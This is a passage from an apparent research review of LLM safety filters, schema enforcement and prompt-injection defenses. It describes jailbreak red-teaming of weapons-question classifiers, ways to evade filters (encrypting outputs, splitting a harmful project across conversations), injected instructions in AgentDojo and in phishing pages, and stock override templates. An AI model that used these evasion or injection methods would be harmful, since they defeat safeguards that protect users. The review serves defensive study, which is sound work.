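Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Averaging over neighboring tokens keeps a single odd token from blocking a whole reply. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the decision in those cases uses a weighted average of the two scores.

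Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it produced answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
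| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer classifiers clearly use less compute, though the 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not the model's. The security gain is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also protected different models. Still, in 1,736 hours, testers found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the normal detail, which is a strong result for a filter on free text.

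The last column comes from a trial on real traffic in December 2025. It counts all flagged queries, some of which may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the first version. But their rebuild of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains only a small part of the drop.

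False-alarm rates also depend on how much a developer chooses to block. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier against that technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that makes harmful ones less likely to get through.

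The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Neither announcement gives a false-positive rate, so the 85% doesn't show how many harmless requests the classifier still diverts. Mistakes can also cost users money, because as of September 2026 Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, in the categories where it finds its false-positive rates lowest.

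OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' own refusals, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's classifier results.

### A guardrail for one job

A company that runs a single-purpose assistant can use a narrower test than whether a message is harmful. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail, which tests whether a message belongs to the agent's job. Developers list in plain language what users may ask and what the agent may answer. An LLM then allows or blocks each user message and each final reply.

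Pal and colleagues compared several versions of a guardrail on about 2,000 messages for four kinds of agent. With only a general description of the agent, the guardrail caught 92.6% of attacks but 57.3% of off-topic requests, meaning harmless requests outside the agent's job. With a refined list of permitted requests, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of off-topic requests, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. With only a list of forbidden requests, it caught 87.2% of attacks and 14.5% of off-topic requests. The comparison somewhat favors the permitted list, because Pal and colleagues based the benchmark's labels on the same list they gave the guardrail.

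Uber reports that its guardrail has a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. The guardrail also rejects overlong prompts, which make up 2.1% of traffic, before the model processes them. If most of those prompts are legitimate, the reported false-block rate can't include them.

Uber accepted weaker protection partly for speed. In one test, the model it deployed approved 15% of attacks and took a median of 95 milliseconds. A similar model approved only 7% but took 150 milliseconds, which was over Uber's limit. The evaluation covered direct attacks by users but not instructions hidden in documents or tool results, like the seller's planted note in the refund assistant example.

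### Why most alarms are false

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose an application receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. A guardrail that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would catch 95 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would be an attack.

In general, if attacks make up a share π of requests, the guardrail detects a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests, then

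$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With d = 0.95, f = 0.01 and π = 0.0001, 0.94% of flags are real attacks. In a million requests, raising detection to 100% would catch only five more attacks and barely change that share. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms and raise the share to 16%. For half of the flags to be real attacks, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

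Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack can do. Suppose the refund assistant sends every flagged request to an employee, at $5 per review. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the reviews cost about $50,000. Because the field check caps each payment at $200, the 95 attacks could have taken at most $19,000, so the shop would be better off without the guardrail. At a 0.05% rate, the reviews cost about $3,000, and the guardrail could pay for itself. The harm from weapon-making instructions has no such cap, which is why Anthropic was willing to block nearly all biology queries for a time.

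False alarms also do less damage if a flag leads to something milder than a refusal. Anthropic's probe sends suspicious exchanges to a better classifier, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to another model. The refund assistant could hold a flagged payment for a day.

### Can a filter recognize harm from text alone?

Better classifiers can lower both error rates, but there are theoretical reasons to think no filter on free text can bring both to zero. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues make an influential three-part argument for this in *LLM Censorship* (2023).

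The simplest argument uses encryption. Suppose a user has the model combine a harmful reply with a secret key of the same length to produce a coded text. For any harmless reply of that length, some other key would have produced the same coded text. A filter that receives only the coded text cannot tell the two cases apart, so it either passes the harmful reply or blocks the harmless one.

Code raises a similar problem for filters. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it has a given nontrivial behavior, such as deleting a file. So when a model writes code, no filter can always predict what that code will do.

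A user can split a harmful project into questions that a chemistry student might ask, put them in separate conversations and combine the answers. Each answer is harmless on its own, so a filter that examines them one at a time can't detect the harmful project.

Real systems don't have to satisfy the assumptions behind these arguments. The encryption argument assumes that the filter receives only the output, but an exchange classifier also receives the prompt, which may contain the key or explain the code. Public-key encryption would let the model write a reply that even this classifier couldn't decode, though the harmful question might still be visible. A filter can also block anything it can't interpret, though this causes more false alarms.

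The argument also assumes that disguising the output doesn't make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4, which correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less, and stronger models may lose less accuracy.

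Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for all programs, but a filter could still judge nearly all the programs people request correctly, or reject any program it can't verify. The combination argument has the fewest weak points. Tracking a user across conversations helps, but an attacker can open several accounts or use several companies' models.

So the theory rules out perfect filtering of free text, but it doesn't predict how often a filter will fail. It doesn't limit format checks in the same way, because a program can determine whether an object matches a simple schema like the refund assistant's. But that schema's message field contains free text, so all the difficulties of filtering free text still apply there.

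### Where the categories blur

Products often mix these kinds of checks. LLMGuard, one of the toolkits that Wang and colleagues survey, combines trained classifiers with a personal-data detector that searches for the patterns of phone numbers and email addresses. The detector works like a field check but has the purpose of a guardrail, so either label is reasonable. Wang and colleagues classify this kind of pattern matching as a rule-based guardrail.

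The mechanism matters more to a developer because it determines what the check can guarantee. A pattern rule can guarantee that the refund message contains no run of ten digits, but not that it contains no phone number, because the model could spell one out in words.

The word "allowlist" causes similar confusion. The refund assistant's allowlist is a list of exact values, while Pal and colleagues use the word for descriptions of permitted requests, which an LLM compares with each message. Their allowlist can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but unlike a list of exact values, it makes mistakes at a measurable rate.

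Vendors also recommend schemas as a defense against attacks. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to pass structured outputs between the steps of an agent. It argues that injections often depend on the model generating free text for the next step, and that fixed fields and lists of values close this channel. If the model that processes a seller's notes can return only "refund", "reject" or "escalate", it can't pass on a link that leaks the customer's address or a new instruction for the next model. A schema without free text would also leave a jailbroken model little room to give weapon-making instructions.

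The argument is sound for outputs that the schema excludes, but it doesn't cover wrong choices among the allowed values, and it is much weaker once a schema includes a field like the refund message. Zhang and colleagues also found that a schema with no room for a refusal can make jailbreaks easier. Finding out which effect is larger requires experiments that use the same model and attack and change only the output format.

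## Experiments without an attacker

The comparison is easier to run without an attacker. A researcher gives a model the same honest requests twice, once with the schema only described in the prompt and once with it enforced, and checks whether the replies are right. Several researchers did this in 2026, and their results concern wrong actions that happen without an attacker, such as sending $78 when the shop owed $39.

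Enforcing a format turns nearly all invalid replies into valid ones. This makes an application more useful if the new replies are right, but less safe if they are wrong. For example, a payment service that would reject a malformed object will act on a valid one even if its contents are wrong.

### Three hundred restaurant orders

OrderBench, the source of the avocado and peanut errors described earlier, is the test closest to a safety question. Li wrote a seven-item menu with sizes, extras, allergens and dietary labels, and 300 customer orders, 30 in each of ten categories. Five categories cover ordinary difficulties, such as quantities, requests like "no onions", and changes to only one of two items. The other five involve allergies, diets, and items or extras that the restaurant doesn't sell. For each order, a model had to return a status (accept, ask for clarification, or reject for safety),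 the items, and any allergies or diet the customer mentioned. Li worked out the correct output for every order in advance, so no other model had to judge the replies.

Four open models processed every order twice, for a total of 2,400 calls. The prompt contained the schema as text both times. In the second run, Li also switched on the provider's strict schema enforcement.

Semantic success means that the object could go straight to the kitchen. An accepted order counts as a success only if its status, products, quantities, sizes, additions, removals, and recorded allergies and diet all match the correct object. An order that the model should not accept counts as a success if the status is right, the item list is empty, and the allergies and diet match.

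Unsafe acceptance is a narrower measure that counts replies accepting an order the restaurant must not carry out, because the order conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something that isn't on the menu. Leaving out a default size is a semantic failure but not an unsafe acceptance.

| Model | Schema-valid: prompt only → enforced | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
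| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

GPT-OSS never broke the schema but got almost one order in five wrong. Most of these errors were minor. With enforcement, it chose the right status for 98.7% of orders and accepted no unsafe ones, so at most four of its 56 failures involved a wrong decision about whether to accept an order.

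Gemma's figure is worse when limited to the only five categories where unsafe acceptances occurred, which cover allergies, diets and missing menu items. With enforcement, Gemma unsafely accepted 125 of the 150 orders in those categories, or 83%.

Li compared the two modes with McNemar's test, which uses only the orders where the modes gave different results and calculates how likely a split that uneven would be by chance. Neither semantic success nor unsafe acceptance changed significantly for GPT-OSS or Qwen. Unsafe acceptance fell significantly for Llama (p = 0.001) and Gemma (p = 0.013). Semantic success also rose significantly for Gemma (p = 0.031), but only to 2% of orders, which is too low to be useful. Li ran eight of these tests, and only Llama's drop in unsafe acceptance would remain significant after a strict correction for that number.

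Even Llama's improvement may be due less to enforcement than it seems. Without enforcement, 31.3% of its replies broke the schema, and an ordinary validator would have rejected them. Li didn't report how many of the unsafe acceptances were in those replies, so a prompt plus a validator might have done as well as enforcement. With enforcement, Llama also gave the right status to a smaller share of orders (69.7%, down from 74.3%), so it made other kinds of wrong decisions more often.

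One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." Qwen, with the schema enforced, accepted fries with cheese sauce. A lookup in the menu's allergen data could catch this if the application has a record of the dairy restriction. If it gets allergies only from the model's output, the check fails whenever the model leaves one out, and about 5% of replies recorded allergies wrongly. A tick box on the order form would be a safer source of allergy information.

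A tighter schema would also have helped. With enforcement, 111 of the 193 unsafe acceptances were orders for items or extras that the restaurant doesn't sell, such as a burger with pineapple. A schema that listed the allowed extras would have made pineapple impossible to order, but the model could still have substituted something else from the menu. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety policy, and asking the customer when a check fails, but did not measure how many unsafe orders this would stop.

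The orders are synthetic, each exchange ends after one reply, and every customer is honest. GPT-OSS's result of zero therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a customer who tries to manipulate it. The other experiments in this section don't include an attacker either.

### What happens to invalid replies

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tracked how often small models give valid but wrong answers. The models had fewer than three billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three of these models each answered 1,000 artificial problems in each of five formats, for 15,000 replies. The problems included two-step arithmetic, tracking who holds an object, and true-or-false logic.

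Ray defines the constraint tax as the accuracy lost when a developer enforces a format:

$$\text{Tax} = \max(0,\ \text{Acc}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{constrained}})$$

The formula sets gains to zero, so an average of these taxes would make enforcement look worse than it is. Sorting the replies into three groups is more informative. The table compares JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced schema, and counts an answer as right only if its format is also usable. In a separate experiment, the calendar test, one model was asked to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries.

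| Test | Format | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, three small models | Prompt only | 12.0% | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| | Enforced | 11.0% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Same problems, Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt only | 39.0% | 43.6% | 17.4% |
| | Enforced | 23.7% | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Calendar entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompt only | 91.5% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| | Enforced | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% |

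In the main test, enforcing the schema eliminated invalid replies but did not increase the number of right ones. An application with a validator would have blocked 38.5% of the prompt-only replies. With the schema enforced, it would have acted on nearly all the wrong answers.

Some of the blocked replies contained right answers in broken objects. If those answers count, the models were right 19.7% of the time with the prompt alone and 11.0% with enforcement, so code that repaired the objects could have produced more right answers than enforcement did.

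The averages also combine gains and losses. The share of usable right answers fell by 6 and 13 percentage points for the two Qwen models in the main test, but rose by about 16 for SmolLM2, which rarely managed the format by itself. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed when Ray switched to a different constrained-decoding engine.

In the calendar test, the model produced valid entries with or without enforcement, but enforcement still lowered accuracy by 43.5 points. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the entry had the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. This suggests a problem with how the model filled that field under enforcement, rather than a general loss of ability. A developer could catch many of these errors by checking that the duration also appears in the request.

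Larger models gain more from enforcement, or at least lose less. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and the share of correct calls by 5.5. About a third of the net gain in valid calls was therefore a gain in correct calls, and the rest were incorrect calls that software would still execute.

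Enforcement helps most when the model has the right value in the wrong form. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* gives the example of a price written as the text "4.98" instead of a number. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), enforcement fixed a call with a wrongly capitalized argument name, but not one that left out an optional argument, because the schema allowed the omission even though the request implied a value.

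In a larger comparison, *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on extracting data from 995 everyday office emails, such as support tickets, sick-leave requests and equipment loans. GPT-4o wrote the emails from known data, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tried five combinations of prompts and enforcement. The two best both included the schema and an example in the prompt, and one of them also used software to enforce the schema.

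Enforcement cut complete failures from 1,597 to 18, out of about 21,900 replies. Perfect replies fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, so roughly 1,700 more replies were readable but contained at least one error. Missing keys and values fell from 2,879 to 1,169, while wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. One reply can contain several errors. Much of the drop in failures came from the small Phi-3 models, which did badly on the prompt-only version.

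A validator can easily detect a missing field, but a wrong employee number may go unnoticed until someone acts on it. Tenckhoff and colleagues therefore conclude that enforcement moves the work from repairing formats to checking meaning. When they enforced the schema without describing it in the prompt, the number of perfect replies fell to 6,129, so developers who enforce a schema should still explain it to the model.

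### Larger commercial models

The Structured Output Benchmark covers more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's replies on text were schema-valid 99.9% of the time, but only 48.6% of them were right in every field. This standard is strict, since an answer of "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American", as does a correct list in a different order. About 3% of the text benchmark's expected answers may also contain errors. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed.

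Most of the benchmark compares models without changing how the format is enforced, but one small experiment on 115 meeting transcripts varies the enforcement. The last column divides the share of correct values by the share of valid replies, because invalid replies get no credit in the benchmark.

| Model | Schema-valid: prompt only → enforced | Correct values | Correct values per valid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
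| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

The last column barely changes. Enforcement allowed some Gemini replies to pass the format check when they would otherwise have failed. These replies were about as accurate as the rest, so most of their values were wrong too. This result is milder than Ray's because enforcement didn't make the models' answers worse, but more wrong values still passed the format check.

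GPT-5.4 gave valid replies less often with enforcement. Singh and colleagues don't explain why, but their 2,048-token limit may have cut some replies short.

The errors can be hard to spot. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". Both are plausible age ranges, so no type, pattern or range check would tell them apart. A company that used the model's answer would leave out its intended customers aged 15 to 24.

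### What retries repair

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) studied validate-and-retry with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and custom rules. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions about general knowledge and company finances in three steps: identify the people or things involved, gather facts, and write an answer. The prompt described the schema, but nothing enforced it during generation. When a reply failed validation, the application sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts.

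Retries were very effective at fixing format errors. Of 704 first attempts that failed, 679 were later followed by a valid reply, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Of all 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed, but most of these failures came from Claude Haiku 4.5. The failure rate was 9.3% for the other eight models together and 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Haiku put every one of its 475 first replies inside a code fence, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code, although the prompt prohibited this. Removing the fences is easy, but doing so would have made only 48% of the fenced replies from all models valid. Most of the others also broke a length limit. The prompt stated the limits, but the error message mentioned only unreadable JSON, so the model received no length error until it had removed the fence. All 24 Haiku steps that used up their retries ended on a length error. Verma suggests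 removing the fence before writing the error message, but has not tested this.

Some replies failed because the validator's rules were too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times for writing too much, typically exceeding a limit of 250 or 400 characters by a few dozen. When Verma checked the same replies against a schema with higher limits, all 18 passed. A GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which the validator rejected because identifiers had to start with a letter. The identifier matched the address, so the check blocked a reasonable answer.

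None of the 2,875 attempts that reached the rules for comparing fields broke any of them. These rules checked, for example, whether a stated number of facts matched the length of the list.

The study does not measure whether the answers were right, before or after a retry. A model might drop a needed warning to meet a length limit, and the result would still count as a repair. The study also has no condition with retries but no error message, so it can't separate the effect of the message from that of another attempt.

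Retries can't fix a valid but wrong answer, because nothing triggers them. In Ray's main test, 49.5 of every 61.5 valid prompt-only replies were wrong, so an application that retried until a reply passed would end up with a wrong answer about 80% of the time, even if each retry were independent. A useful retry requires a validator that can detect the error, for example by looking up the order in a database.

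### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Ray's results suggest that a format can make a model's answers worse as well as hide its errors. The idea became prominent with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that strict formats could hinder reasoning but improve classification, where a model has to choose from a list. In JSON mode, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a set of medical diagnosis questions. When models first answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format, most did about as well as with no format.

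Later researchers disputed how general the harm is and what causes it. One possible cause is constrained decoding, which can push a model toward replies it would rarely produce otherwise. Another is the request itself, since a model asked for JSON may reason less. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two by using the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, which gave 72 combinations.

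In 39 combinations, the format significantly reduced accuracy. Asking for the format in the prompt was enough to cause the loss in 36 of these, and enforcement alone caused it in the other three. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Models also tended to write less when asked for a format, and 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the same model's free answers.

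When a model first answered in prose and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in two, which fits this explanation. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replied improved accuracy in 43 combinations and reduced it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, which adds real expense in a busy application.

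Newer commercial models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. Enforced JSON caused them little trouble either, but GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points under enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem, and these replies still matched the grammar. A developer who switches formats should therefore test the answers again, even if the model handles JSON well.

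In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. The long schema asked for a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, verified steps and a final answer, and nearly half of Haiku's replies hit the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. Much of the original loss would also be visible in a real application, because a format check rejects truncated JSON.

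GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without truncation, so its errors would have passed a format check. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's accuracy from about 56% to 17%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 59%. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only with a function call, the model solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text.

The evidence on stronger models is thinner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both prose and JSON, but two later runs with the long schema gave only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, which makes the original result hard to rely on. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON on 133 competition problems. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). When the model could reason before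 answering, the gap shrank to 2.3 points and was not statistically significant.

Other evidence also suggests that format has little effect in most settings. Fan cites a 2026 analysis in which Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan's experiments used prompts, JSON mode and function calls, without strict schema enforcement, and the largest losses were in mathematics. A refund decision usually needs less calculation, so the loss may be smaller. None of these studies tested Astra or Fable 5.

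A format seems to do the most harm when it makes a model answer before it has worked the problem out. The refund assistant's object has this weakness, because the model writes "decision" and "amount" before any explanation. A model with hidden reasoning can work out beforehand that only one jug was cracked. For a model without it, the developer could put a short reasoning field first, or let the model answer in prose and have a second call fill in the object. The second call needs checking too, since Tam and colleagues found that converting a free answer into a format occasionally introduced new errors.

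## Attack experiments on format and content checks

A validator may catch a model's accidental errors, but an attacker can look for errors that pass its checks. Researchers have mostly tested format checks against attackers as one part of a larger defense. The overall results can be impressive, but working out how much the format check contributed takes some effort.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications in which an agent works for a user while an attacker plants instructions in the data. It has four environments: an office workspace with email, a calendar and files; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The agent gets one of 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and carries it out by calling tools, which are functions that read or change the environment.

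The attacker's goals include sending the user's money to another account and passing a phishing link to a colleague. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email or on a web page. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to over 900 cases.

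When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the environment to see, for example, whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
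- The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

A defense needs all three because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

In the original tests, the best-worded attack on GPT-4o succeeded in about 48% of cases. A simple defense called a tool filter cut this to 7.5%. The filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, so an agent asked to summarize emails never gets the tool for sending them. Like an allowlist, the filter can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, and in 17% of the cases, the tools that the user's task requires are enough to carry out the attack.

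### Passing on only the data the agent expects

A tool often returns much more than the agent needs. An agent that wants an email address may call a contact lookup that also returns a phone number, a description and comments, and any of these could contain an injection. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, therefore put a format check on the data coming into the agent. Their method, called ParseData, has five steps:

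1. The agent decides to call a tool.
2. A prompt asks the model what data it expects back, in what format, and under what constraints. It might answer that it needs a date written as year, month and day, or an age between 0 and 120.
3. The tool runs and returns its result.
4. A second prompt gives the model the result and the list of expected data. It tells the model to ignore any instructions in the result, copy out only the listed values, and write "None" for any that are missing.
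5. The agent receives those values and nothing else.

In an agent version of the refund assistant, the model might expect only a price and a quantity from the order record. The rest of the record, including a note planted by a seller, would then be removed.

The method does little when the expected value is a long text, such as an email the user wants summarized. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a second module, CheckTool, which gives the tool result to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the application can reject the text or have the model delete the words that triggered the call. Otherwise, the text goes through unchanged.

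Both modules use a language model. The expected format is specified only as a line in a prompt, so what counts as a date or a sensible age depends on the model, and the check lacks the guarantees of a validator written in code. The model that extracts the values also processes the attacker's text and could follow instructions in it.

Yu and colleagues tested three open models on AgentDojo with three fixed-template attacks. One labels the attacker's request as a to-do item, another tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, and the third presents the request as an important message from the user. The comparison included four existing defenses: the tool filter, a trained injection detector, repeating the user's request after each tool result, and marking tool results with delimiters.

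The table covers the important-message attack, which was the strongest. Each cell gives the results for GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, in that order.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% / 22.2% / 29.8% | 61.9% / 49.5% / 83.5% |
| Delimiters | 23.3% / 13.2% / 25.1% | 70.1% / 50.5% / 80.4% |
| Repeated request | 14.8% / 11.8% / 16.9% | 69.1% / 54.6% / 77.3% |
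| Tool filter | 5.7% / 5.6% / 7.9% | 64.9% / 44.3% / 72.2% |
| Trained detector | 4.1% / 5.3% / 6.3% | 39.2% / 34.0% / 37.1% |
| ParseData | 4.5% / 1.7% / 2.0% | 54.6% / 38.1% / 63.9% |
| CheckTool | 2.4% / 2.3% / 2.1% | 53.6% / 33.0% / 42.3% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 0.5% / 0.0% / 0.1% | 48.5% / 28.9% / 45.4% |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 0.3% / 0.2% / 0.0% | 44.3% / 27.8% / 37.1% |

With both modules, the attack success rate stayed below 1% for every model and template, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Qwen completed 81 of the 97 user tasks without a defense, and 44 or 36 with both modules, depending on their order. Few companies would deploy an agent that completed about half as many tasks, unless a single successful attack could be very expensive.

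ParseData alone is the defense closest to a format check. It stopped between 83% and 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it reduced utility less than the combination did. Qwen did better still when the extraction prompt included the whole conversation. It then completed 72.2% of tasks, the same as with the tool filter, while the attack success rate was 1.2% instead of 7.9%. This is probably the most useful result in the study, although the other two models completed fewer tasks with the extra context.

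With CheckTool followed by ParseData, Qwen oddly completed more tasks under the important-message attack (49.3%) than when nobody attacked (37.1%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra processing causes mistakes on clean data but works as a defense on attacked data. That could explain why attacks do little damage, but it hardly explains why Qwen would complete more tasks under attack. Part of the gap may come from the mix of tasks, because the two rates weight the environments differently. Environments with more attacker goals contribute more attacked cases per task.

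### Attacks that try to break the format

An attacker may succeed just by making the output unusable. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) studied this problem in software that uses a language model to detect phishing sites, which are fake pages that steal passwords. The model receives a page's address, HTML and screenshot, and returns a JSON object with a true-or-false field, is_phishing, and an explanation. The criminal who runs the page controls almost everything the model receives.

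Koide and colleagues wrote 25 injections. In some, they claimed that the page was a university project or a security exercise. In others, they asked for a different file format, new field names or an answer in Esperanto. In one, they told the model to reply as a police dog. A model responded by putting "Woof," in the true-or-false field, so software that requires true or false would get no verdict, although the model's explanation still listed the signs of phishing.

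An attacker could also leave the detector without an answer by deliberately provoking a safety refusal. In a separate test with injections only in the page's address, GPT-5 with a simple prompt refused to answer whenever the address contained one well-known injection phrase. Providers have good reasons for letting refusals override the schema, but doing so makes this attack possible.

The defense, InjectDefuser, has three parts. The prompt marks all page content as untrusted, a lookup supplies the real web domains of the brand that the page appears to imitate, and a validator checks the model's reply. The validator tests JSON syntax, required fields, types and ranges, and looks for unexpected fields. It repairs small violations and flags serious ones as possible injections.

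For the main test, Koide and colleagues put each of the 25 injections in eight places on fake login pages for ten brands, for a total of 2,000 pages. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |

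These figures don't show how much the validator contributed. Researchers usually measure this with an ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time and measures the difference. The first version of the paper doesn't include one, because Koide and colleagues thought the layers depended on each other too much for a system with parts removed to be realistic.

The scoring makes it even harder to tell how much the validator contributes. Any reply without a valid "true" counts as a successful attack, even if the validator catches it. The validator can therefore lower the attack success rate only by automatically repairing bad replies, not by rejecting them. GPT-5's five remaining failures were all malformed JSON, which any parser would reject. If the detector treated every unreadable reply as a phishing verdict, GPT-5's rate would fall to zero. Koide and colleagues considered this policy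 but warn that it would block legitimate sites whenever the model failed for an unrelated reason.

Other results suggest that the validator mattered less than the model and the prompt. InjectDefuser applied the same checks to all four models, but the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% to 61.7% across models. GPT-5 explicitly pointed out an injection in 871 of its explanations, and Llama 4 in three.

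All 2,000 pages were phishing pages, so the test couldn't measure false alarms on legitimate sites. Koide and colleagues also searched a public database of scanned websites and found no malicious page with a clear injection of this kind, so criminals did not seem to be using the technique widely yet.

### An ablation of content checks

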